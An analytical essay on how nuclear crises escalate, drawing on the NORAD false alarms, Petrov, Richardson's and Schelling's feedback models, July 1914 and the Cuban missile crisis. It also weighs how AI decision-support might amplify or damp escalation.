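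Saperstein models an arms race in which each side's military spending depends on the other's through a curve like the logistic map. Spending settles down if the two sides react mildly, but becomes chaotic if they react strongly enough. He fitted the model to the years before the Second World War, with France, Britain and the Soviet Union on one side and Germany and Italy on the other.

Saperstein's result was weak. Faber and Koppelaar (1995), in *Chaos Theory and Social Science*, point out that he estimated each equation from only two observations, which makes the estimates almost worthless. Even with these estimates, ten of the 12 equations fell in the stable range. Only the Soviet response to Germany was chaotic, and the Soviet response to Italy alternated between two values. Saperstein also did not check whether chaotic arms races lead to war more often than stable ones. Earlier studies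 had reached conflicting results on whether arms races of any kind lead to war.

Saperstein later used the idea more modestly. *Chaos As A Tool for Exploring Questions of International Security* examines whether predictions from a model of rival states are meaningful, and uses chaos to represent an unstable crisis. This is a reasonable way to test a model, because nobody should rely on its forecasts if a tiny change in its assumptions turns peace into war. The test doesn't show whether real states behave like the model.

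### Why crisis records cannot settle the question

The direct way to demonstrate chaos is to run a system twice from almost the same starting point and watch the results diverge. Nobody can rerun a crisis, so the alternative is to look for signs of chaos in a long series of measurements. Five officers at the US Air Command and Staff College tried this with data on wars.

Tagarev, Dolgov and colleagues (1994), in *Chaos in War*, analysed American aircraft losses in Vietnam, nearly 200 days of army casualties in western Europe in 1944 and 1945, and 53 years of defence spending. They concluded that chaos is present in warfare, but their own survey of methods gives reasons to doubt this. Researchers who measured how fast nearby paths diverge usually used about 2,000 data points even for series they called "short", and some used 5,000 or more. Tagarev and colleagues also found that one of their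 main measures changed with the part of a curve they chose to treat as straight. They had hoped to test a computer wargame too, but its five-day campaign produced at most 30 data points.

Chaos is even harder to identify in a crisis. A crisis may last only days, its records are incomplete, and the leaders may change their aims halfway through, which is like changing *r* in the middle of a run. Measurement errors also add noise. Faber and Koppelaar explain that the points from a chaotic process lie on a smooth curve when there is no noise, but noise scatters them around it. With enough scatter, an analyst cannot tell chaos from a simple linear process with random disturbances. Analysts therefore cannot determine from crisis records whether crises are chaotic.

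### Clausewitz and the unpredictability of war

Beyerchen based his case for treating war as nonlinear on *On War*, the unfinished book by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), rather than on statistics. In his reading, Clausewitz understood that every war is nonlinear and that nobody can calculate its course in advance. An opponent's reactions change the problem a commander is trying to solve. Minor incidents also pile up, and any of them may prove decisive, but a commander may not be able to tell which one will.

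Clausewitz compared the task of a theory of war to keeping an object suspended between three magnets, which stood for popular passion, chance and the government's policy. Beyerchen connects this with a classroom demonstration in which a pendulum swings over three equally strong magnets in a long, intricate path that nobody can repeat exactly. This illustrates sensitive dependence. Beyerchen also quotes Clausewitz's remark that states can have such "a mass of inflammable material" between them that a slight quarrel sets off an explosion. This is closer to a threshold, and it fits the alarm calculation well, since the political tension corresponds to the prior and the quarrel to the alarm.

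Clausewitz also explained why wars do not always escalate to extremes. They take time, have a history, and have results that are never quite final, so governments have chances to reconsider. Beyerchen reports this explanation, but writers who cite him on the unpredictability of war tend to omit it.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, applies this reading of Clausewitz to AI. He argues that war is nonlinear, so machines cannot predict its outcomes well enough to replace a commander's judgement. In a shorter version for CSIS, a Washington think tank, he discusses false positives that set off escalation under the heading "Butterfly effects". A false positive that triggers an order is a threshold effect rather than chaos, which the butterfly usually represents, and people can often prevent it by adding a check. He also contrasts "linear algorithms"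 with a nonlinear world, although modern neural networks are nonlinear and can learn nonlinear relations from data. His stronger point is that data on nuclear crises are so scarce that developers would have to train a model on simulations. The resulting uncertainty would remain even if crises were linear.

### The NORAD test data, 1979

The threshold idea is easier to test, because warning systems have produced false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, the data came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers. The simulated data had somehow reached the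 live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault.

The alarm spread to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and the same picture appeared at both. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without President Jimmy Carter aboard. Duty officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included him.

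Officers stopped the alarm by checking the sensors directly. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit a real attack, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, forwarded by William Odom (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars detected none. The conference dismissed the threat in less than six minutes.

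The alarm calculation shows why this check was so powerful. A simulated attack should look like a real one, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a display that operators could not mistake for an ordinary glitch, so studying it more closely would probably not have helped. The satellites and radars could reveal the error because they did not depend on the faulty display, and Brown partly credited direct links between the sensors and their users. Agahi suggests that AI could compare signals and recognise a faulty sensor, and such a tool might have exposed the 1979 error sooner. But a tool that merged the feeds and showed only a combined probability could have hidden the disagreement between them that exposed the error.

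Accounts differ on whether the alarm put nuclear forces on higher alert. Brown told Carter that it had not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert. A later collection from the National Security Archive adds that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was closest to the event, but he was also defending the system he ran.

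### The NORAD chip, 1980

Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Seven months later, NORAD's computers produced three more false alarms from a different source.

NORAD regularly sent SAC and the Pentagon a message that gave the number of missiles detected, normally "000". In the early hours of 3 June 1980, some of the zeros turned into twos, and the message showed first two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip and a badly designed message. The effect was clearly out of proportion to its cause, since changing one digit from 0 to 2 could add either two missiles or 200, depending on the digit's position.

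SAC sent bomber crews to their planes and had them start the engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, for reasons that are still unclear. The president's command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground, and this time NORAD launched no fighters. Commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars again showed nothing.

NORAD then left its computers running to find the fault, and three days later the error returned. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, reports that duty officers dealt with it without calling a threat assessment conference. Some SAC crews started their engines, but the president's command post did not move. The response was smaller this time, probably because the officers had seen almost the same data three days earlier and trusted the alarm less. Their distrust was sensible,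 but it could be dangerous if a real attack followed a series of false alarms.

In the best-known story about these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from Odom, who reported that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Odom called again and put the number at 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection, following the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball places them on 3 June 1980.

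### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow. The likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle. Tensions were high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

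Petrov reported the alarm up the chain of command as a malfunction. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Still, he admitted that he had not been sure.

Unlike the reason that settled the NORAD alarms, Petrov's first reason came from the alarm itself. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the crisis prior is 5% and an alarm makes an attack 84% likely. Suppose also that one real attack in 50 would begin with just five missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show just five. Five missiles are then 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, so the probability of an attack falls from 84% to about 17%. With these invented numbers, Petrov's argument would bring the estimate back below the 50% threshold even without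 the radars.

The argument would have failed in November 1979, when the display showed the kind of attack everyone feared. It could also mislead an officer whose opponent really began with a few missiles. Software could apply the same reasoning only if its developers had thought to specify what a plausible attack looks like.

It is hard to say how close the incident came to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed the warning on as genuine. His decision removed one chance for the error to grow, but nobody knows how many other chances remained.

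### If the alarms had come at a worse time

In all these cases, someone had a few minutes to check the alarm against other evidence or common sense. According to *Time*, Brown told Carter in 1980 that automated warnings would sometimes be misleading, but that there was "no chance" of irreversible action on ambiguous computer information. He trusted the people who read the data.

Sagan was less reassured, arguing that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if relations with Moscow had been more strained or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. In the alarm calculation, strained relations would have raised the prior probability of an attack. A missile test would have weakened the cross-check because the satellites would have detected real launches, although far fewer than the display showed. Sagan also objected that officials blamed a chip or an individual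 for what he saw as flaws in the design of the command system.

The consequences of crossing the threshold also changed in the late 1970s, when American planners added an option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. In a memo, Odom argued against a rapid launch on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019). He added that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, believed the new option weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack before responding.

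None of these calculations includes the other side's reaction. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, which could start a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm five days after it happened. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected the American alert at the time or Moscow learned of it from the newspapers.

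## Feedback between adversaries

If Soviet forces had gone on alert in response to the American alarm of June 1980, American satellites might have detected the alert, and real military activity would then have appeared to support an alarm caused by a faulty chip. This would have been a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens the original change.

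Reinforcing feedback strengthens the change that caused it. For example, a sound system howls when its microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, and automatic trading programs can deepen a fall in prices by selling in response to it. Damping feedback works against the change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. In a crisis, an alert can frighten the other side into an alert of its own, which is reinforcing feedback, or persuade it to back down, which is damping feedback.

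Whether a reinforcing loop runs out of control depends on its loop gain, the factor by which a change has grown or shrunk after one full trip round the loop. Suppose State A puts ten extra bombers on alert, State B readies some missile launchers in response, and A reacts to the launchers by readying six more bombers. The loop gain is 0.6, and if it stays there, A will next add about four bombers, then about two, and end up with 25 extra bombers on alert. If A had reacted with 12 bombers instead of six, the gain would be 1.2 and each step would be larger than the last.

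### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His best-known model describes an arms race between two states. If *x* is State A's level of arms and *y* is State B's, then:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is how fast A's arms are growing. The term *ay* is A's reaction to B's arms, and *a* measures how strongly A reacts. Richardson called the term −*mx* fatigue: the more arms A has, the more their cost holds it back. The constant *g* is A's grievance against B, which pushes A to arm regardless of what B does. If A is content, *g* is negative. The second equation describes B in the same way.

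Richardson left open what *x* and *y* measure. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) notes that they can stand for budgets, warships or even feelings of hostility, which makes the model easy to apply but hard to test. In a crisis, they could stand for forces on alert, with time measured in hours or days instead of years.

Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. Solving the two equations gives the resting point:

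*x* = (*ng* + *ah*) / (*mn* − *ab*) and *y* = (*mh* + *bg*) / (*mn* − *ab*)

The two states return to this point after a disturbance only if *mn* is greater than *ab*, as the university lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show. In other words, fatigue must outweigh reaction. If B permanently adds one unit of arms, A eventually settles *a*/*m* units higher, and B then responds with *b*/*n* times A's increase. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the change by *ab*/*mn*, and the condition keeps this loop gain below 1.

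### When both sides misread each other

In an invented example, *m*, *n*, *g* and *h* all equal 1, and *a* and *b* equal 0.8. The two states are identical, so each settles where *x* = 1 + 0.8*x*, which gives *x* = 5. The rounds of reaction also add up towards 5. Each state's own grievance contributes 1 unit, its response to the other's grievance 0.8, its response to the other's response 0.64, and so on.

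Now suppose that each government relies on AI analysis that makes the other side look 15% more threatening. Each reacts 15% more strongly, so *a* and *b* rise to 0.92. The table shows this case and three others.

| How threatening each side looks to the other | *a* and *b* | Loop gain | Where each side settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% less | 0.68 | 0.46 | 3.1 |
| Unchanged | 0.80 | 0.64 | 5 |
| 15% more | 0.92 | 0.85 | 12.5 |
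| 30% more | 1.04 | 1.08 | Nowhere |

In the last row, each reaction is larger than the one before, so both sides keep arming without limit. (The formula gives a resting point of −25, which is meaningless for a number of weapons.) Growth becomes unlimited at 25%, where *a* and *b* reach 1.

Richardson's equations are linear because each side's reaction is proportional to the other's arms, but the resting point in this example, 1/(1 − *a*), is not proportional to *a*. Making each side look 15% more threatening adds 7.5 units to its rival's arms, while making it look 15% less threatening removes only about 1.9.

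An error on one side does less harm. If only A's analysis exaggerates by 30%, the loop gain is 0.83 and the race still settles, with A at 12.1 and B at 10.7. B more than doubles its arms even though its own analysis is accurate. With B's analysis still accurate, A's would have to exaggerate by more than 56% for the race to grow without limit.

The loop also takes time to have an effect. If both sides start at 5 and then begin to exaggerate by 30%, they reach 6.2 after one unit of time, compared with 5.6 if they exaggerate by 15%. A short crisis could end before anyone could tell which path it was on.

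Reinforcing feedback also amplifies restraint. If A drops its grievance, so that *g* falls from 1 to 0, A settles at 2.2 instead of 5, and B settles at 2.8 even though its own grievance has not changed.

### How well the model fits real arms races

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' total defence spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances reacted equally strongly, and found that their total spending grew each year by about 73% of its excess over £195 million. Reaction outweighed fatigue, so the race was unstable. In Richardson's interpretation, goodwill between the alliances would have covered about £195 million of spending, and spending in 1909 exceeded that by £4 million.

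The fit is very close but is based on only four data points. Smith adds that spending can grow exponentially for domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms manufacturers, and the same figures would fit that explanation. Later researchers have found only limited evidence that any pair of states follows stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better examples from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

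With three states in the model, each pair can be stable on its own while the group is not. Suppose three identical states each react to every rival with a strength of 0.6, and fatigue and grievance are 1 as before. Any two alone would settle at 2.5. Together, each faces two rivals and reacts with a combined strength of 1.2, so the race has no limit.

Richardson also considered a version of his model in which states react to the gap between their rival's arms and their own. In that version, arms levels always settle, however strongly states react, because the gap closes as they catch up. He thought this kind of rivalry had some effect but could not be the only factor, since arms races do occur.

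The model most obviously leaves out choice. As the political scientist James Fearon puts it, Richardson's states react automatically and decide nothing, including whether to attack. Richardson knew this, and wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A president who recognises the loop can refuse to take the next step, which amounts to lowering *a*. The model shows where the reactions lead if nobody refuses, but not how likely that is.

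### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides who do stop to think could still frighten each other into a war that neither wants, with a small risk of attack growing through a "multiplier" effect as each side feared the other's fear. His later version of the argument, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

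Schelling's answer depends on how fear affects behaviour. In his first model, two states calculate the best strategy and follow it. Peace is worth 1 to each, and a war in which both attack at once is worth 0. A state that attacks by surprise gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5, so both prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. But each has some chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality or by accident, and both know how large this chance is.

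If the chance is 20% on each side, holding back has an expected value of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both states hold back. Each can see that the other has reason to hold back, so the fear of being feared doesn't raise the chance that either will attack above 20%. If the chance is 80% on each side, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice above 50%. One dangerous state is enough to make both attack, because the other will attack in self-defence and the first, knowing this, will attack too.

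In this model, small fears therefore have no effect on the decision until one of them crosses a threshold and makes war certain, so they do not compound. This result depends on both sides knowing the probabilities and trusting each other to calculate, and AI advice could weaken this condition. If A does not know how B's software will interpret A's next move, A cannot be sure that B sees the same reasons for restraint.

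Fears compound when they change how likely a side is to attack by mistake. A householder frightened by an armed burglar is more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to shoot too. Schelling found that rational decisions about warning systems can produce the same feedback. Officers can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and reducing one error usually increases the other. When an attack seems more likely, a side can sensibly require less evidence before responding. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so the other side has more to fear and requires less evidence too.

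Suppose each state has a 2% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point in the other's total chance of attacking adds half a point to its chance of attacking by mistake. Each state's total chance of attacking then settles at 4%. If each point adds 0.8 points instead, the total settles at 10%. Schelling's condition for stability, that the product of the two reactions be below 1, is the same as Richardson's condition on the loop gain.

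Like the nervous householder, a committee can become more likely to vote for war as the apparent danger rises, even if all its members are calm. This can happen when members disagree about how much danger would justify an attack and the vote depends on who happens to be present.

Schelling warned that some improvements to warning systems make matters worse. Engineers may reduce the false alarms that come with a given rate of detection, and the state may respond by making the system more sensitive, so that it ends up with more false alarms than before. Both sides could gain by agreeing to use less sensitive settings, but neither could check the other's, because the settings depend on how long officers will wait to be sure, which no inspector can see. The same would apply to an alert threshold inside a decision-support system.

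### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The states Schelling describes know what each other wants. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of how misjudging each other's aims leads states to war.

In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. One arms itself or issues threats, expecting the other to become more careful. The other sees aggression and responds in kind. Since the first state believes its intentions are obviously peaceful, it takes the response as proof of hostility. In the deterrence model, one state really is aggressive. Its opponent makes concessions, hoping to satisfy it, and the aggressor concludes that it can safely demand more. The two models imply opposite policies. Reassurance can stop a spiral but may encourage an aggressor. Firmness can deter an aggressor,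 but it may make a spiral worse.

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) points out that states have gone to war both after overestimating an opponent's hostility and after underestimating it. The British and French politicians who appeased Hitler misread him completely, and in the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight.

This limits what can be concluded from the Richardson example, in which AI analysis that made each side look 15% less threatening calmed both. The states in Richardson's model never treat a rival's restraint as an opportunity. If one did, the same analysis could leave its opponent unprepared.

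Jervis also notes that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives. He thought it worth investigating whether they more often misread its situation. Software that labels a movement of launchers as "hostile intent" would encourage this habit, while software that examined what the other state had just seen might correct it. Either kind would be hard to test, because Jervis observes that historians may be unable to determine a state's intentions even with all the records open. There are therefore few past crises for which anyone could confidently judge the software's answer.

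Better information would help with some spirals more than others. Van Evera's teaching note *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes three causes. States may overestimate how readily others will give in to threats. They may misunderstand another state's interests, as the United States did in 1950 when its forces in Korea approached the Yalu River and it didn't realise that China considered it vital to keep them away. Or they may face a security dilemma, in which a state knows that its defences threaten others but sees no other way to be safe. An AI adviser that explained China's view of the Yalu might have prevented a misunderstanding, but it could do little about a pure security dilemma, since that doesn't arise from a mistake.

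Analysts disagree about how AI will affect escalation. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Johnson argues that AI will speed up spirals of action and reaction and leave fewer chances to de-escalate, though he does not measure the effect. In *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022) examined several decisions that leaders might face as a conventional war approached nuclear use. They concluded that combinations of new technologies could encourage nuclear use in some scenarios and restraint in others. They also doubted that technology alone would determine what leaders decide, since leaders also weigh political, legal and moral considerations.

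### Synthetic feedback loops

Generative AI can summarise what an adversary has done and write scenarios of what it might do next. According to one recent argument, such "synthetic foresight" could bring about the crises it describes through a "synthetic feedback loop". In this loop, a system repeatedly produces vivid scenarios of escalation until planners come to regard an unlikely event as realistic. In a crisis, it attaches a precise probability to an ambiguous movement, and leaders treat the figure as a finding and raise their alert level. The adversary, perhaps using a similar system, reads the alert as preparation for an attack and raises its own alert level, which seems to confirm the original scenario.

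Its main illustration is a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2028. An American system gives an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. American commanders disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system then puts the probability of an American strike at 91%, and China mobilises missile brigades. The American system raises its estimate to 95%.

The estimates rise partly because each system counts the other side's reaction as new evidence, as in the earlier case of the launchers and bombers. Suppose State A's software starts with a 20% probability that B is planning an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. In normal times, B would move its launchers in 80% of cases if it were planning an attack and in 20% if it were not. A movement therefore multiplies the odds by four and raises the estimate to 50%. Two more movements raise it to 80% and then 94%.

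But suppose that A has been dispersing bombers before each of these movements. B would then be likely to move its launchers whether or not it meant to attack, perhaps in 90% of cases if it did and 75% if it did not. Each movement now multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and after three movements the estimate is 30%. The difference between 94% and 30% comes entirely from whether the software accounts for A's own actions. Developers could correct this error, but B would still be afraid, and if B were growing more willing to strike first, as in Schelling's warning-system model, the true probability of an attack would be rising too.

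The weakest step in the argument is the claim that one state's AI-generated scenario can change an adversary's behaviour in a way that then seems to confirm the scenario. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether people trust a machine's forecast too much, or whether language models tend to recommend escalation, but no case of this feedback between states has been documented. The Taiwan crisis is not evidence of it, because it is fiction, written with help from language models including ChatGPT. Unless a scenario leaks, an adversary can react only to what leaders do because of it. Even under this argument, AI could support restraint if governments design and use it well.

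### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the classic example of military measures triggering one another. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, Austria-Hungary prepared to punish Serbia. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate how much the military measures contributed to the war.

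On 24 and 25 July, the Russian government approved secret preparations that would speed up a later mobilisation. German officers were alarmed when they learned of them, because the Schlieffen Plan required most of the German army to attack France first and try to defeat it before Russia was ready. Every day of Russian preparation reduced the plan's chances of success. On 28 July, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that the military situation was "becoming from day to day more unfavorable for us". Russia ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary on 29 July and a general one on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later.

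This looks like a loop with a gain above 1, and some historians have described it in similar terms. Barbara Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The historian Marc Trachtenberg objects that such accounts excuse the politicians. He argues that the Russians knew their preparations could provoke Germany, since they tried to hide them, and that they understood, like everyone else, that events could move very quickly if Germany responded. In his view, they went ahead because they had decided to support Serbia even at the risk of war. The general who headed Russia's mobilisation section later wrote that war was already settled after the decisions of 24 July, though Trachtenberg thinks this is probably an overstatement.

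Trachtenberg also shows that the same measures pushed Germany towards both negotiation and war. Until 29 July, German leaders thought Russia was bluffing. When the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned of the partial mobilisation, he demanded, at three in the morning on 30 July, that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. The Russian move had frightened him into diplomacy, which is damping feedback, but it also strengthened the case for fighting before Russia grew any stronger. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut the negotiations short, but points out that there would have been little negotiation without the earlier military measures. Nobody could have said in advance whether *a* in Richardson's equations was positive or negative.

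Other contributors to the forum think the sequence of mobilisations matters much less. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because it expected to be weaker than Russia within a few years. Stephen Schuker largely agrees. If they are right, feedback explains little about 1914, since one government wanted the outcome. Jervis leaves the dispute open in his introduction and doubts that historians will ever settle it. The case therefore cannot show that feedback alone led unwilling governments into war.

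Accurate information can feed a reinforcing loop. The German army knew a good deal about the Russian preparations, which made its generals press harder for action. With better sensors, they would probably have done so a day or two earlier.

The damping feedback was also slower than the reinforcing feedback. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Germany that Britain would probably intervene in a continental war but could obtain satisfaction for Austria-Hungary through mediation. On 31 July he went further, offering to put any reasonable German proposal to France and Russia and to stand aside if they rejected it. Luigi Albertini, whose history of the war's origins Trachtenberg quotes, thought that Grey had probably not yet drafted this offer when Berlin learned that Russia was mobilising its whole army.

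## October 1962: several small events in one crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better case than the outbreak of war in 1914 for studying how a war that nobody wanted could begin. Historians still argue about whether some government wanted war in 1914, but there is much less doubt that both John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to avoid a war over Cuba.

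After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October, which he called a quarantine. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. Between those dates, Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 2, one step short of nuclear war, with nearly 3,000 warheads aimed at the Soviet Union, according to the journalist Dobbs (2008). The main incidents described here took place within about two days at the end of that week.

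### Missile tests during the alert

Before dawn on 26 October, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas intercontinental missile on a test flight over the Pacific. The Air Force had scheduled the test before the crisis and never cancelled it, though it had since fitted nuclear warheads to nine other missiles at the base. Sagan, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), found that senior leaders in Washington did not know about the launch.

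The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out that Soviet observers might have known about the warheads without knowing that this missile carried none. But the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962, so probably nobody there saw the launch in time to react. The incident stayed small because of this gap in Soviet defences, which no one had intended as a safeguard.

A second test that afternoon alarmed the Americans themselves. Their missile-warning radars all faced north, so the Air Defense Command had hurriedly turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba. A backup at Laredo, Texas, was not ready until 28 October. The Moorestown operators expected at most five minutes' warning of an attack. When a Titan II missile launched from Florida appeared on their screens, they took a few tense minutes to establish that it was flying away from the United States. Kelly (2012), in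 *The Role of the Morristown NJ Radar Station*, quotes Sagan's explanation that officials had postponed a test that might have frightened Soviet forces in Cuba, but nobody had arranged to tell the new radar sites about other tests. Officials corrected this by the next day.

The crisis connected the test programme and the emergency radar, which were otherwise unrelated, and the alert created other hidden links. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the alert, so they believed that war had begun. An officer checked with Duluth, and a car raced onto the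 runway to stop the planes. The rule against drills had made the false alarm more convincing, just as a high prior does in the alarm calculation.

### Two U-2s on 27 October

At about 11:20 a.m. Washington time on 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without Moscow's approval. Defence minister Malinovsky's written report to Khrushchev (Malinovsky, 1962) is dated 10:45 the next morning.

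Kennedy's advisers could not tell that the order was local. That morning Khrushchev had added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and the two events could easily have looked like parts of one plan. The advisers had earlier favoured attacking a missile site if it brought down a U-2, but Kennedy decided to wait. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that Anderson's death may have helped to avert a nuclear war. If the death frightened both leaders into settling, it was damping feedback, like the Russian mobilisation that briefly pushed Bethmann Hollweg towards negotiation in 1914.

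Forty minutes after Anderson's plane fell, another U-2 crossed into the Soviet Union. Captain Charles Maultsby had flown from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Compasses are useless near the pole, so he was steering by the stars, but the northern lights hid them and he strayed more than 1,000 miles off course. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down.

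SAC officers could follow both Maultsby and the fighters on a screen, because American listening posts were intercepting the reports of Soviet radar operators. They did not share this information at first, since warning the pilot openly might have revealed the interception. A navigator in Alaska estimated Maultsby's position by asking whether he could see the sunrise. He couldn't, so he had to be far to the west. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara heard that the plane was missing at 1:41 p.m. and told Kennedy four minutes later, about an hour and three quarters after it had entered Soviet airspace. According to National Security Archive (2008), even the colonel in charge of Maultsby's wing had not known that he was flying to the pole.

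The Air Force sent two fighters armed with nuclear missiles to guide Maultsby home and keep the Soviet planes away. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says the pilots could have fired these missiles at their own discretion. A navigation error could therefore have led to a nuclear explosion without any decision in Washington. The Soviet fighters failed to bring down the U-2, and Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided to an airstrip in Alaska. Khrushchev had an interest in making the intrusion sound dangerous, but he made a reasonable point when he wrote to Kennedy the next day that such a plane could easily be mistaken "for a nuclear bomber, which might push us to a fateful step".

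### The submarine B-59

On the same day, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. It was one of four diesel submarines that Moscow had sent towards Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. The Americans dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface, a procedure Washington had described to the Soviet government three or four days earlier. The submarine commanders said in later interviews that the message never reached them (National Security Archive, 2012). Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, compared Russian memories with American logs and thinks B-59's captain did receive it.

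The batteries were almost flat, the temperature on board was between 45 and 50°C, and men were fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

In the popular story, Savitsky wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo but needed all three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this version but warns that the details are controversial. Arms Control Wonk describes a vote in which Arkhipov used his veto.

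Vadim Orlov, the witness behind the story, led the submarine's radio-intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he remembers an explosion stronger than the others, after which Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the torpedo made ready, shouting that war might already have started. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote or a refusal.

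Other crew members remember a second dangerous moment, after B-59 had surfaced that night. Peace News summarises their accounts from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. An American patrol plane flew low over the submarine with its searchlight on, apparently firing. Savitsky thought he was under attack, hurried below and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. The signals officer, who was following him and carrying a searchlight, got stuck in the conning tower. Arkhipov, still above, saw the destroyer Cony flashing an apology for the plane's behaviour, so he called down to stop the preparations.

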